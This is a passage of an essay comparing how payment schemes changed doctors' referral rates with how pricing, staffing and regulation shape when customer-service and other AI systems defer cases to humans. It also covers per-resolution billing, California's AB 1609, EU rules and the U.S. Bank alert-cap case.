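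Fundholders did not pay for emergency admissions, and the 2003 paper found that these did not change. The published version adds two comparisons, one with emergencies and one with planned operations that the budget did not cover. The estimated effect is 3.5% relative to emergencies and 4.9% relative to the uncovered operations. Former fundholders were therefore probably not just sending more patients to hospital for every reason.

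Part of the gap could have come from record-keeping. Fundholders had a reason to dispute admissions that a hospital wrongly charged to them, but no reason to report admissions that it had missed, so their recorded admissions may have been too low. That bias would have ended as soon as the budgets did. But Dusheiko and colleagues found that the gap kept narrowing into the second year, so at least some of the change was in what doctors did.

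Fundholders' admissions fell slightly further in the scheme's last year. Practices could keep their surpluses for another four years, so they still had a reason to save, and they could postpone referrals until the operations no longer came out of their budget. Comparing only the scheme's final year with the first year after it would have mixed these temporary effects with the lasting one.

These results are good evidence that a budget changes the threshold. They do not show which threshold was better for patients, because the data cover admissions, not recovery. The effect was small for such a large change in price, perhaps because doctors could not pay themselves the savings.

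The selection effect can also distort comparisons between AI companies, because a company that signs a contract rewarding it for retained cases may already have been keen to keep them. Comparing its deferral rate with other companies' rates would then exaggerate the effect of the contract. Based on the published figures for England, the simple comparison would have overstated the effect of the budget by about two-thirds.

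### The year that set the budget

When a practice became a fundholder, its budget depended on the number of planned admissions it had made the previous year. An extra admission that year cost the practice almost nothing and increased its future budget.

In *Do doctors respond to financial incentives?*, Croxson, Propper and Perkins (2001) looked at four years of admissions from just under 60 practices in North West Anglia. Planned admissions rose by about 10% in the year before a practice joined the scheme and fell by a similar amount in the year it joined, although some people had argued that doctors' other motives would prevent this. According to the paper, the practices kept their inflated budgets for as long as the scheme lasted. Because the total NHS budget was fixed, the extra money came from practices outside the scheme.

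A deferral target based on a deployer's own past deferral rate creates the same incentive. Suppose an AI normally defers 2,000 of 10,000 cases per quarter, and a manager will get a bonus next quarter for reducing deferrals by 10% from this quarter's level. The manager raises the threshold so that the AI defers 2,200 cases this quarter. Next quarter's target is now 1,980, so the manager can earn the bonus with only 20 fewer deferrals than usual.

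If a regulator tries to protect customers by forbidding a deployer to defer less than it did in a baseline quarter, the rule can give the deployer a reason to defer less during that quarter. A deployer that normally defers 2,000 cases a quarter could defer only 1,800 in the baseline quarter and be allowed to defer 10% less than normal afterward.

A deployer can inflate its baseline more easily than a practice could, because it can change the deferral threshold for one quarter and then change it back, while a practice that wanted a bigger budget had to send real patients to hospital for a year. It would therefore be safer to take the baseline from a period before anyone at the company knew about the target. Comparing the deployer with similar deployers that have no target could also reveal an inflated baseline. Croxson and colleagues made this kind of comparison with practices that had never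 joined the scheme and others that had joined years earlier.

### Capitation, fees and salaries

*Ontario's Experiment with Primary Care Reform* (Sweetman and Buckley, 2014) reports that the share of family doctors in Ontario, Canada, working under traditional fee-for-service fell from about 95% in 2000 to 28% by 2013. Many doctors moved to blended payment, which combines several methods. In the main capitation model, capitation made up about 70% of a doctor's pay in 2009/10, according to the OECD's *Better Ways to Pay for Health Care*.

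*Family physician remuneration schemes and specialist referrals* (Sarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) followed doctors from 2005 to 2013, some of whom switched from blended fee-for-service to blended capitation. The analysis gave more weight to doctors who resembled those in the other group and allowed for fixed differences between individual doctors. Those who switched made about 5% to 7% more specialist referrals per year, and the cost of referrals was 7% to 9% higher. Earlier evidence, from soon after Ontario introduced the capitation model, had shown fewer referrals, so the effect may take time to appear. According to Western University, where Sarma works, the team still did not know whether the extra referrals were necessary.

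A later study that compared different doctors found much larger gaps. Rahman, Kirkwood and colleagues (2025), in *Association between primary care physicians’ practice models and referral rates to specialists*, counted referrals by 9,301 Ontario doctors in 2019. Doctors working alone under pure fee-for-service made 20.2 referrals per 100 patients, those in a common blended fee-for-service model made 28.3, and those on blended capitation without a wider care team made 34.7. The blended capitation rate was 23% higher than the blended fee-for-service rate, compared with 5% to 7% for doctors who switched. Adjusting for doctor and patient characteristics narrows this gap to roughly 14% for female doctors and 18% for male doctors. Much of the remaining gap may reflect which doctors choose each model, as it did in England.

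Norway offers a cleaner test because some doctors there have worked under both salary and fee-for-service within a few years. In *How does the type of remuneration affect physician behaviour?*, Brekke, Holmås and colleagues (2018) studied locums, who fill in for absent family doctors and are paid the same way as the doctor they replace. Most were early in their careers, and their posts were usually short. For the 471 locums who had worked under both arrangements between 2009 and 2013, the researchers compared each doctor's decisions on salary with that doctor's decisions on fee-for-service.

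Under fee-for-service, the share of consultations that led to a hospital referral was over 15% lower. The same doctors saw 26% more patients per day, held more long consultations and ran more tests. On those figures, referrals per day would have risen slightly despite the lower referral rate. The effects came largely from locums who later chose permanent fee-for-service posts, which suggests that doctors who care more about money respond more strongly.

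Keeping more patients did not seem to harm them. The chance of an emergency hospital admission within a week of a consultation was almost 19% lower under fee-for-service. The extra care cost about $700 to $800 for each emergency admission avoided, well below the average cost of one. Fee-for-service doctors may also have seen more people with minor complaints, which would lower both rates, but Brekke and colleagues adjusted for diagnosis, age and other illnesses.

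A fall in referrals is not always under-deferral. These doctors earned more by doing more for the patients they kept, whereas a flat fee for each case an AI finishes rewards keeping the case but not doing extra work on it.

Adding fees to the capitation payments of Copenhagen's family doctors in 1987 had similar effects. *Changing remuneration systems* (Krasnik, Groenewegen and colleagues, 1990) analysed one-week records from 71 of the doctors, before the change and twice afterwards. By November 1988, specialist referrals had fallen by 23% and hospital referrals by 32%, while treatments that now earned a separate fee had almost doubled. These effects are larger than those in Norway or England, but the sample was small and the doctors recorded their own work.

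Two weaker studies point the same way. *The effect of capitation on GPs' referral decisions* (Iversen and Lurås, 2000) presents a model of a Norwegian trial, which predicted that referrals would rise when capitation replaced a fixed practice allowance. An exploratory analysis of participating doctors supported the prediction. *Effect of capitation payment method on health outcomes, healthcare utilization, and referrals* (Boachie and Amporfu, 2024) reports a survey of 500 malaria patients in Ghana, which found that clinics on capitation were more likely to refer them than clinics paid a set price for each type of illness. The two payment methods operated in different regions, so other regional differences could explain the result.

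### Weaker effects in the United States

American research gives less support to the idea that payment determines referrals. Christopher Forrest of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues studied 14,709 visits to 139 doctors in 31 states by privately insured patients in managed care plans, which try to control the cost of treatment. Among plans that required a family doctor's approval before a patient saw a specialist, referral rates were similar whether the plan paid the doctor by capitation or by fee. AHRQ, the government agency that funded the study, summarises it in *Capitated payments and gatekeeping practices have minor effects on referrals*.

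The one exception was referrals for chronic conditions and for discretionary reasons, which were more common in gatekeeping plans with capitation (15.5%) than in plans without gatekeeping (9.9%). Payment may matter most when the doctor could reasonably decide either way. For an AI, the equivalent cases are those close to the threshold for deferring to a human.

The similar overall rates don't rule out an effect as small as Ontario's, because a 5% difference would be hard to detect among 139 doctors with widely varying habits. Doctors with patients in several plans may also treat them all alike instead of checking how each plan pays.

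Forrest (2003) reviewed the wider research in *Primary care gatekeeping and referrals* and found little evidence that gatekeeping had much effect on American referral rates. Patients in US gatekeeping plans were twice as likely to get a specialist referral as patients in the United Kingdom. Forrest notes that specialists are plentiful in the United States and scarce in the United Kingdom, where patients often wait a long time to see one. The supply of specialists might therefore affect referrals more than how family doctors are paid. For AI systems, the equivalent is the number of people available to take deferred cases.

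Stronger incentives did reduce doctors' spending at one American insurer. *Incentives in HMOs* (Gaynor, Rebitzer and Taylor, 2001) used the internal records of a health maintenance organisation, an insurer with its own network of doctors. From 1991 to 1996, the insurer held back 20% of family doctors' fees. The doctors belonged to panels of 3 to 30, and if a panel's patients cost less than a target, its doctors got the withheld money plus half of the savings. A typical doctor gained about 10 cents for each dollar of care avoided, and medical spending fell by an average of 5%. Spending covers much more than referrals, but every doctor in the network was a gatekeeper and could save money by referring fewer patients.

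One of these doctors described a way to reduce referrals without lowering the standard of care. The doctors in his panel trained to recognise which skin conditions needed a dermatologist, and he reported that their referrals fell dramatically. In the cost model, training raises *p*, the chance that the first decision is right, so more cases clear the same threshold. A falling deferral rate can therefore mean that an AI has improved, that its deployer has lowered the threshold, or both.

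Grumbach, Osmond and colleagues (1998), in *Primary care physicians' experience of financial incentives in managed-care systems*, surveyed 766 managed care doctors in California's largest urban counties. Of these, 57% felt pressure to limit referrals and 17% believed this pressure compromised care. Doctors with an incentive tied to referrals had 2.5 times the odds of reporting pressure that compromised care, although the confidence interval was wide, from 1.2 to 5.0.

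Keating, Landon and Ayanian (2004) found less pressure in Minnesota, where 26% of 619 doctors reported pressure to limit referrals. Doctors who received income directly from capitation were more likely to report it. This may still fit the theory that capitation increases referrals, because the word covers different arrangements. A referral saves the doctor money if the fixed payment covers only the doctor's own work, but costs the doctor money if the payment must also cover specialists' bills, as it did under fundholding. Similarly, the effect of a fixed-price AI contract on deferral depends on who pays for the human reviews.

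Doctors' reports of feeling pressure are weaker evidence than a change in referrals, since doctors can resist pressure or blame it for decisions they would have made anyway. But the surveys suggest that many doctors noticed the conflict and some objected to it. A few may have referred patients even though it cost them money, which would help explain why the measured effects are small.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

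Incentives should push AI systems in the same direction as they pushed the doctors. Measuring the effect should also raise the same problems, including voluntary participation and baselines that participants can influence.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.84 cut deferrals by three-quarters. None of the studies of doctors found a change that large. One reason is that doctors have duties to the patient. Professional bodies can discipline them, patients can sue them personally, and many would feel bad about withholding a referral a patient needed. An AI system may follow instructions that put the customer first, but it has no professional licence that could be revoked if it didn't.

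Doctors may also stop responding to payment once they earn enough. Krasnik and colleagues thought the Copenhagen doctors aimed for a target income instead of the highest possible one, partly because the number of consultations rose at first and then fell back. A company with shareholders has less reason to settle for a target income.

Doctors also differ in how many patients they refer. In Ontario, Rahman and colleagues found that male doctors over 70 referred 20% fewer patients than those under 40, after adjusting for other differences. Female doctors in groups of five or more referred 53% more than those practising alone. A change in payment affects thousands of doctors with different habits, and some hardly respond. In England, the early joiners responded much more than the later ones.

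Patients who suspect that their doctor is too slow to refer can sometimes see another, who may decide differently. Software removes most of this variation by applying one threshold to every customer, so those who contact the same company again will usually face the same one.

Some deployers may respond no more strongly than doctors did. Many may leave the vendor's default setting alone, so a new fee or a rise in staff costs might change nothing for months. But when somebody reviews the setting, the whole effect can occur in one day.

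Changes in an AI's deferral threshold are also easier to study. Nobody recorded the referral thresholds of English doctors, so Dusheiko and colleagues had to infer a shift of a few percent from four years of admissions at thousands of practices. A deployer can record the exact threshold, the date of each change and the AI's confidence in every case. The record would also need to cover prompts and staffing, which affect deferral.

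## Customer service AI paid by the resolution

Many vendors of customer service AI now earn a fee when the AI finishes a conversation and nothing when the customer asks for an employee instead. English GP practices with fundholding budgets had a similar incentive, since they saved money whenever they treated a patient themselves.

### Three ways to charge

Under *per-resolution* pricing, the vendor charges for each conversation it counts as solved by the AI. Fin charges $0.99, with 50 resolutions included in a $49 monthly plan. Zendesk charges $1.50 if the buyer commits to a volume in advance and $2.00 otherwise, according to Kira's *Zendesk AI agents*, an article on another AI vendor's blog that cites Zendesk's pricing page.

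Under *per-conversation* pricing, the vendor charges for every conversation the AI takes part in, whatever the result. Salesforce charged $2 per conversation for its Agentforce agents when it launched them in 2024. Under *per-seat* pricing, the deployer pays a monthly fee for each employee who uses the software.

| Pricing | Seller's income if the AI finishes | Seller's income if the AI hands over | Error it rewards |
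|---|---|---|---|
| Per resolution | The fee | Usually nothing | Under-deferral |
| Per conversation | The fee | The same fee | Neither, or slight over-deferral |
| Per seat | No change | No change at first, more seats later | Slight over-deferral |

A vendor paid per conversation saves a little computing when its AI hands over early. If the fee is per seat, more handovers eventually require more staff, so the vendor sells more seats. Both incentives are weak, because a vendor whose AI handed over everything would soon lose the contract.

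Some vendors combine these models. My AskAI's *Zendesk AI Pricing Explained* (2026) describes a Zendesk bill with seats at $19 to $169, an AI assistant for staff at $50 per employee, and resolution fees on top. If the AI takes over all 600 conversations that an employee handles in a month and the deployer gives up the seat, Zendesk loses at most $219 in monthly fees and gains $900 in resolution fees. In this example, Zendesk still has a financial incentive for the AI to keep cases.

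Advance payment can also give the deployer a reason to avoid handovers. If a shop has paid for 5,000 resolutions and used 4,000, the next 1,000 cost it nothing extra, while every handover still takes staff time. Fin's included resolutions expire at the end of each month, which adds to the pressure to use them.

### What counts as a resolution

Suppose the torn jacket was a sale item, and the AI wrongly tells the customer that the shop never refunds sale items. Under Fin's terms, the vendor earns $0.99 if the customer replies "ok thanks", which is a *confirmed resolution*. It also earns $0.99 if the customer leaves, because 24 hours of silence after an answer counts as an *assumed resolution*. The vendor earns nothing if the customer asks another question or asks for a person.

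According to Fin's help page, if a customer is frustrated with the answer and leaves without asking for more help, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution and the deployer pays for it. Even if an employee joins the chat, the deployer still pays for a resolution if the customer has received an answer and has not explicitly asked for more help.

The definition is looser for phone calls. Intercom counts a resolution when a caller asks a question, gets at least one answer and then hangs up, or when the call drops for any reason. It does not charge if the caller asks for a person or gives up while waiting for the transfer.

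This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 customers who contact a shop through its AI.

| What happens | Customers | Does the vendor earn $0.99? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI solves the problem and the customer confirms it | 250 | Yes |
| The AI solves the problem and the customer leaves | 350 | Yes |
| The AI gives a wrong answer and the customer believes it | 60 | Yes |
| The AI fails and the customer gives up | 140 | Yes |
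| The customer asks for a human | 200 | No |

The shop's dashboard shows a resolution rate of 80%, although the AI helped only 60% of customers. The shop pays $792, or $1.32 for each customer the AI helped.

Now suppose the shop makes the option to reach a human harder to find, and 100 of the 200 customers who would have asked for one give up instead. The resolution rate rises to 90% and the deferral rate falls from 20% to 10%. The AI has helped no additional customers, but the vendor earns another $99. The shop may still be pleased, because 100 fewer conversations reach its staff.

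Zendesk's buyers raised the same problem. In April 2025, the analyst firm Opus Research (2025) warned that Zendesk would need clear rules on what "resolved" means, especially for tasks with several steps. That August, a user on Zendesk's forum page *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* suspected that buyers were paying for customers who had abandoned the chat. Someone replying on Zendesk's behalf acknowledged that the company's article lacked information on the definition and promised an update.

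Díaz's *Zendesk AI Review (2026)* reports that since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has treated a conversation as billable only if a language model reads the transcript after 72 hours and decides that the customer was satisfied. eesel AI's *Understanding Zendesk AI pricing* lists three grades of resolution (verified, contained and assisted), only one of which counts against the buyer's paid allowance. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* also reports that buyers pay only for verified results.

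This should remove some of the 140 customers who gave up, since their transcripts may contain repeated questions or an unsolved problem. It is less likely to catch the 60 who believed a wrong answer, because their transcripts show a clear reply and no complaint. To catch them, the model would have to check the answer against the shop's returns policy. Zendesk also earns money when the check confirms a resolution. Customer Service Manager, a trade publication, reports that the AI agent that handled the conversation does part of the verifying.

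The dashboard can show a different figure from the bill. According to Díaz, Zendesk redefined its automation rate in the same release, which raised the rate without changing what buyers paid.

Sierra, another vendor, counts only outcomes that the customer confirms, according to *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, a guide by its competitor My AskAI. In the example above, a vendor using that definition would earn nothing from the 350 customers who got help and left without confirming. To collect the same $792 from the 250 who confirmed, it would have to charge about $3.17 each. It would also have a reason to make its AI press customers to confirm.

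### Paying for the handover

Vendors can reduce the bias by charging for some handovers as well. Intercom now charges for "outcomes", which include both resolutions and *procedure handoffs*, according to its help pages. A procedure is a set of steps that the deployer writes for the AI. For damaged goods, the steps might be to find the order, ask for a photo of the damage and pass the case to an employee. Intercom earns $0.99 when the AI completes these steps, the same as if the AI had resolved the case alone.

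In such cases, the fee no longer gives the vendor a reason to prefer that the AI finish, but the deployer has to have foreseen the need for a human. Intercom does not charge when the AI escalates because the customer asks for a person or shows frustration, or because a general rule for the whole account requires it. The vendor therefore still earns nothing when the AI hands over an unexpected difficulty. Intercom also designs the default for when a customer counts as frustrated. A less sensitive detector would bring in more fees, though this does not show that Intercom has set it that way.

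The deployer has its own reason to avoid planned handoffs, since it pays for both the AI and the employee each time. It can avoid the AI fee by moving the handoff instruction from a procedure to the account's general escalation rules. A shop with 2,000 of these handoffs a month would save $1,980, and its vendor would again earn money only from cases the AI doesn't hand off.

Two other rules in Fin's terms weaken the bias. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. Intercom also doesn't charge if the AI asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, because a clarifying question doesn't count as an answer. The notes in an earlier copy of Fin's terms didn't exclude clarifying questions, and they started the 24 hours from Fin's last "reply" instead of its last "answer".

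In sales, Intercom's prices instead reward over-deferral. Intercom charges $0.99 when the AI decides that a potential buyer does not meet the deployer's criteria, and $9.99 when it decides that the person does and routes them onward, for example to a salesperson. On a doubtful case, Intercom therefore earns $9 more if the AI passes the person on. When the AI over-defers, the deployer's sales staff spend time on people who were never likely to buy.

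### The case for paying by result

Supporters of per-resolution pricing argue that it rewards good answers. A vendor paid by the conversation earns as much from a useless reply as from a useful one, and a vendor paid by the seat earns its fee even if nobody uses the AI. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's Lynch says the approach "aligns our pricing with our users' success" because buyers can review what Fin resolved. His colleague O'Reilly adds that buyers often know what a human resolution costs them and can compare that with the AI's price. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* likewise concludes that paying for verified resolutions ties the price to business results.

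This argument is good evidence that the vendor has an incentive to improve the AI, but it is weaker on when the AI should hand over to a human. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and 40% of customers who get a wrong answer leave without complaint. An attempt then earns the vendor $0.69 on average, while an immediate handover earns nothing. Raising the AI's accuracy to 80% would increase the average to $0.87. The vendor therefore earns more when the AI's answers improve, but on any question it still earns more from attempting an answer than from handing over.

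A better definition of a resolution would not remove this preference as long as a failed attempt costs the vendor nothing.

Letting the AI try first is often reasonable, since a customer who sees that its answer is wrong can ask for a person and lose only a few minutes. But late handovers can be harmful, as the Taobao experiment showed for customers who were already frustrated.

Buyers can also switch vendors if the AI performs badly. This protects customers only if buyers can compare performance, and My AskAI points out that the industry has no standard definition of an outcome. An 80% resolution rate that counts a customer's silence as a resolution may represent worse service than a 60% rate that requires the customer to confirm. Buyers also don't want exactly what their customers want. A shop that avoids a $60 refund because the customer gave up has little reason to leave the vendor that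 helped.

The last part of the argument is that customers with unsolved problems come back. Many do, and Fin's refund rule works as intended if they return to the same conversation. The rule has no explicit provision for customers who phone the shop or start a new chat.

Other customers don't come back even though their problem wasn't solved. In an experiment on Taobao, ratings fell without a measurable change in repeat contacts. This is only indirect evidence on per-resolution pricing, because human workers supervised the AI and the experiment did not test vendors' fees. Vendors' resolution rates can't show whether silent customers were helped, because the rates count most such customers as satisfied. A better test would be to follow a sample of customers across phone, email and chat for several weeks after the AI's last answer, and ask them whether they got what they needed.

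### California's right to reach a human

Lawmakers have started to let customers bypass the deployer's threshold for handing them to a person. California's AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, applies from 1 January 2027 to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. The chaptered text (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*) requires these businesses to let customers ask for a person during business hours through a simple feature, such as a common phrase or menu choice.

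The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. Once an employee has answered, the business must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. It may not present a chatbot as human.

The January version of the bill required access to a human within five minutes, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author. A later version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, allowed 15 minutes or an appointment within one hour. The final law extends the appointment window to one business day, so a company with a full queue can offer a call the next day.

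There are several exceptions:

- The time limit does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail.
- Services with a free option fall outside the law's definition of services.
- Certain regulated utility services are exempt if they comply with the state's existing service rules.
- Consumer reporting agencies and lines reserved for dealings between businesses are exempt.
- Hospitals are exempt for communications about care, including appointments, billing and insurance.
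- Emergencies, outages and unforeseen circumstances excuse a failure to comply.

The hospital exemption is surprising given the reasons for the bill. When the bill passed the Assembly in May, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) warned that delays in reaching a person could affect access to medication and health care. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also named health care among the areas where "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies, is especially harmful.

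CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, and its allies opposed the bill, arguing that it would impose heavy operating and compliance costs, worsen service and raise prices. Reason Foundation, in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), called the original time limits too rigid and said that gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's goals. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, also has an economic interest, since a union for customer service workers gains if companies have to keep more of them.

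The objection about cost has some merit. A company that wants to answer within 15 minutes at its busiest hour needs staff who will be idle at other times, and customers may pay for them through higher prices. But the changes to the bill have reduced this cost. The law treats "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" as a good-faith effort, so a company can argue that hiring more people would have been unreasonable.

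Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is at most $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue. The text leaves unclear whether each delayed customer counts as a separate violation. If so, 1,000 delayed customers could cost the company almost $10 million. If a court treated a month of understaffing as a single violation, paying the penalty could be cheaper than hiring.

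CX Dive reports that an earlier California law requires food delivery platforms to let customers promptly reach a person when automation cannot solve the problem. Applying that rule requires establishing that the automation failed, which the platform may dispute. Under AB 1609, the customer only has to ask for a person, which is easier to prove from the chat record.

### The narrower right in the European Union

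Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, such as online loans. It gives consumers a right to request human intervention when the seller relies on fully automated online processes. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* reports that member states had to apply the rules from 19 June 2026 but have implemented them at different speeds.

According to Freshfields, the right mainly applies before the customer signs a contract, and only "in justified cases" afterwards. Much of customer service concerns problems after the sale, so the right leaves large gaps even in banking and insurance. Freshfields describes a separate right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness. It also describes a rule that online intermediaries must not rely solely on automated tools when users contact them.

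Some news coverage made the new right sound broader than it was. Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* reported in July 2026 that Irish shoppers would soon be able to speak to a person. Ireland's finance ministry was implementing the rules, so they probably came from the financial services directive, which would not help a shopper with a torn jacket.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November to reform EU consumer law, may lead to a general right to a human contact. Elisabeth Grossmann, a member of the European Parliament, welcomed the planned right in a press release from Austria's Social Democrats (SPÖ, 2026). She described passengers who seek compensation for a cancelled flight, get stuck in a chatbot loop and give up their claims.

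According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The proposal would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect much of the EU. A company with $500 million in worldwide revenue could be fined up to $30 million.

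### What a right to a human changes

A customer with a right to reach a human can make the AI defer, whatever its threshold. The right also makes it legally risky to hide the human option. In the example with 1,000 customers, suppose all 140 who gave up now ask for a person. The AI's resolution rate falls from 80% to 66% and the vendor loses $138.60, but up to 140 more people get help. A manager who watched only the resolution rate would think the service had become worse.

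The right can also cause over-deferral. Fin claims that most customers accept an offer of a human even when the AI could have solved the problem. This suggests that some will use the right for simple questions, lengthening the queue for those who need a person more.

The right doesn't help the 60 customers who believed a wrong answer, because they don't know they need to ask for a human. The customer who believes that the shop never refunds sale items is left with the torn jacket, and the vendor still earns its 99 cents.

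## Thresholds set by the number of reviewers

When an AI defers a case, a person has to be available to review it. If there are too few reviewers, the deployer can hire more or have the software defer fewer cases. U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, had its software send fewer cases to reviewers. This led to a criminal settlement in 2018, and the official documents quote the internal memos that explain the choice.

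### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the government when they suspect money laundering or certain other crimes. Starting in April 2004, U.S. Bank used a commercial program called SearchSpace to pick out transactions for its investigators. The fullest account of what followed is a statement of facts from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which U.S. Bancorp, the bank's parent company, accepted as accurate.

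One part of SearchSpace scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. From 2005, the bank added another part, with 22 rules for detecting signs of crime. Each *alert* referred activity to an investigator, so it worked like a deferral. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set the scoring part to produce a fixed number of alerts per month, rather than an alert for everything above a score that indicated a certain level of risk. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while it was growing.

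In its memos, the bank usually justified these cuts as a way to concentrate on the rules, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But it also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. In June 2013, its report on wire transfers flagged over 57,000 customers, some possibly more than once, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. It paid them less than the market rate, and competitors hired some of them away. As early as 2005, an internal document described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a risk.

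### The tests and how they ended

From at least 2007, the bank carried out *below-threshold testing*, in which investigators examined a sample of alerts that fell just outside the limits and would not normally have been reviewed. If many of these deserved a report, the bank was investigating too few alerts.

In December 2009, the bank's anti-money laundering officer sent the chief compliance officer a memo about 47 such cases. Investigators had filed reports on 17 of them, or 36%, although the figure in the memo was 26%. The anti-money laundering officer expected the bank to file 47% more reports that year than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff, and described the team as "stretched dangerously thin". The officer asked for a meeting and got no answer. The officer sent a similar memo in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

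The results had not improved by November 2011, when the employee who ran the tests reported that between 30% and 80% of the sampled cases had led to a report over the past year, depending on the rule. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives these reports, puts the average at 50%. By the logic of Chow's rule, a bank that ignores cases with a 50% chance of being reportable is acting as if an investigation cost at least half as much as a missed report.

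In April 2012, the bank stopped the tests. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. But the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank didn't have the staff to investigate. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the employee who wrote the minutes left this out partly because the regulator could ask to see them.

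A new anti-money laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed number of scored alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. The caps on the rules stayed until 2014.

The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had repeatedly warned it against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. Bank officials did not tell the OCC that they were doing so, even when it asked how they managed alerts. In 2013, new compliance managers prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the alert caps among the bank's weaknesses. The former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the programme, removed the references to caps. The practice came to light in 2014, after a new OCC examiner who had previously worked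 at the bank found evidence of it.

### The missed reports and the penalties

The bank later reanalysed its transactions, mostly over six-month periods, without the caps and other gaps in its monitoring. This produced 24,179 extra alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports, on more than $318 million, to the caps on alerts. Since the caps had lasted for years, the total number of missed reports was probably much higher.

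The bank filed about one report for every 11 extra alerts, a much lower rate than in the below-threshold tests. Other gaps in the monitoring may explain part of the difference, but the rate was likely to drop anyway because the tests sampled the cases closest to the threshold, and cases further away are less likely to be suspicious. The tests showed that investigating alerts just below the threshold would be worthwhile, but multiplying the tests' success rate by the number of ignored alerts would have overestimated the number of missed reports.

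In February 2018, U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $528 million in return for a two-year deferral of criminal charges. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the prosecutors' press release, divides this into a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million penalty from the OCC. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million but counted most of it as paid through the settlement, so the bank owed a further $70 million, bringing the total to $598 million. The payments also covered other failures, including unmonitored Western Union transfers and a late report on a customer who ran an illegal lending business, so the amount paid for the caps alone can't be worked out from these figures.

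According to the Star Tribune, U.S. Bancorp's chief executive, Andy Cecere, said the company accepted responsibility for the past deficiencies. By the time of the settlement, the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

In 2020, FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the capped system was inadequate, and staff had described the shortage of investigators in memos.

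SearchSpace was rule-based software that scored transactions for unusual activity. It did not decide cases the way a refund agent does, and transactions without an alert went through unexamined. But the mechanism needs only a score, a cut-off and a limited number of people, and an AI that defers below a confidence threshold has all three. The main difference in the arithmetic is that the bank reduced human review by raising its cut-off for suspicion, while a deployer does so by lowering the confidence its AI needs to act alone.

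The bank's uninvestigated alerts remained on a list, but an AI produces a finished answer for every case that no human sees, which also gives its deployer more ways to hide a shortage of staff.

### Why every review team needs a limit

A limit on the number of deferred cases is not in itself misconduct. Suppose ten reviewers can each handle 40 cases a day and the AI defers 440. The backlog grows by 40 cases a day, and after 50 working days it contains 2,000 cases, or five days' work for the whole team. Without a rule for which cases to review first and which to leave out of review, urgent cases will be delayed along with the rest.

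Waits become long even before the team reaches its limit. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the standard queueing formula to human review. In this formula, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's time spent on the work. This factor is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time and 19 when they are busy 95% of the time, so getting 19% more work out of the same team makes the average wait almost five times as long.

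*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats deferral as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action could still be reversed. It requires the system to refuse the action when no reviewer can answer in time. U.S. Bank did the opposite and let uninvestigated transactions go through. Refusal is usually safer when an agent tries to delete files, but it would deny a customer with a torn jacket a refund just because the shop was busy. A capacity limit therefore needs a stated default for cases that no reviewer can reach in time, and that default may differ between types of case.

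U.S. Bank was unusual because it had measured the suspicious activity it was missing, left its staffing almost unchanged, stopped measuring and kept the reason from its regulator. It also had less freedom than most deployers, because banking rules required it to set its thresholds according to risk and to employ enough people. FinCEN had already told banks that it considered caps based on staffing reckless.

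### When more deferral catches fewer errors

Sending more cases to the same reviewers can also make the outcome worse. In the first example, the AI gets 76 of the 1,000 refund requests wrong. The shop now has one reviewer, who has 400 minutes a day and divides them equally among the deferred cases. Each minute spent on a case halves the chance of missing an error in it. The reviewer never changes a correct decision.

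| Threshold | Cases deferred | AI errors among them | Minutes per case | Errors caught by one reviewer | Errors caught by two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 18 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 80% | 100 | 33 | 4 | 31 | 33 |
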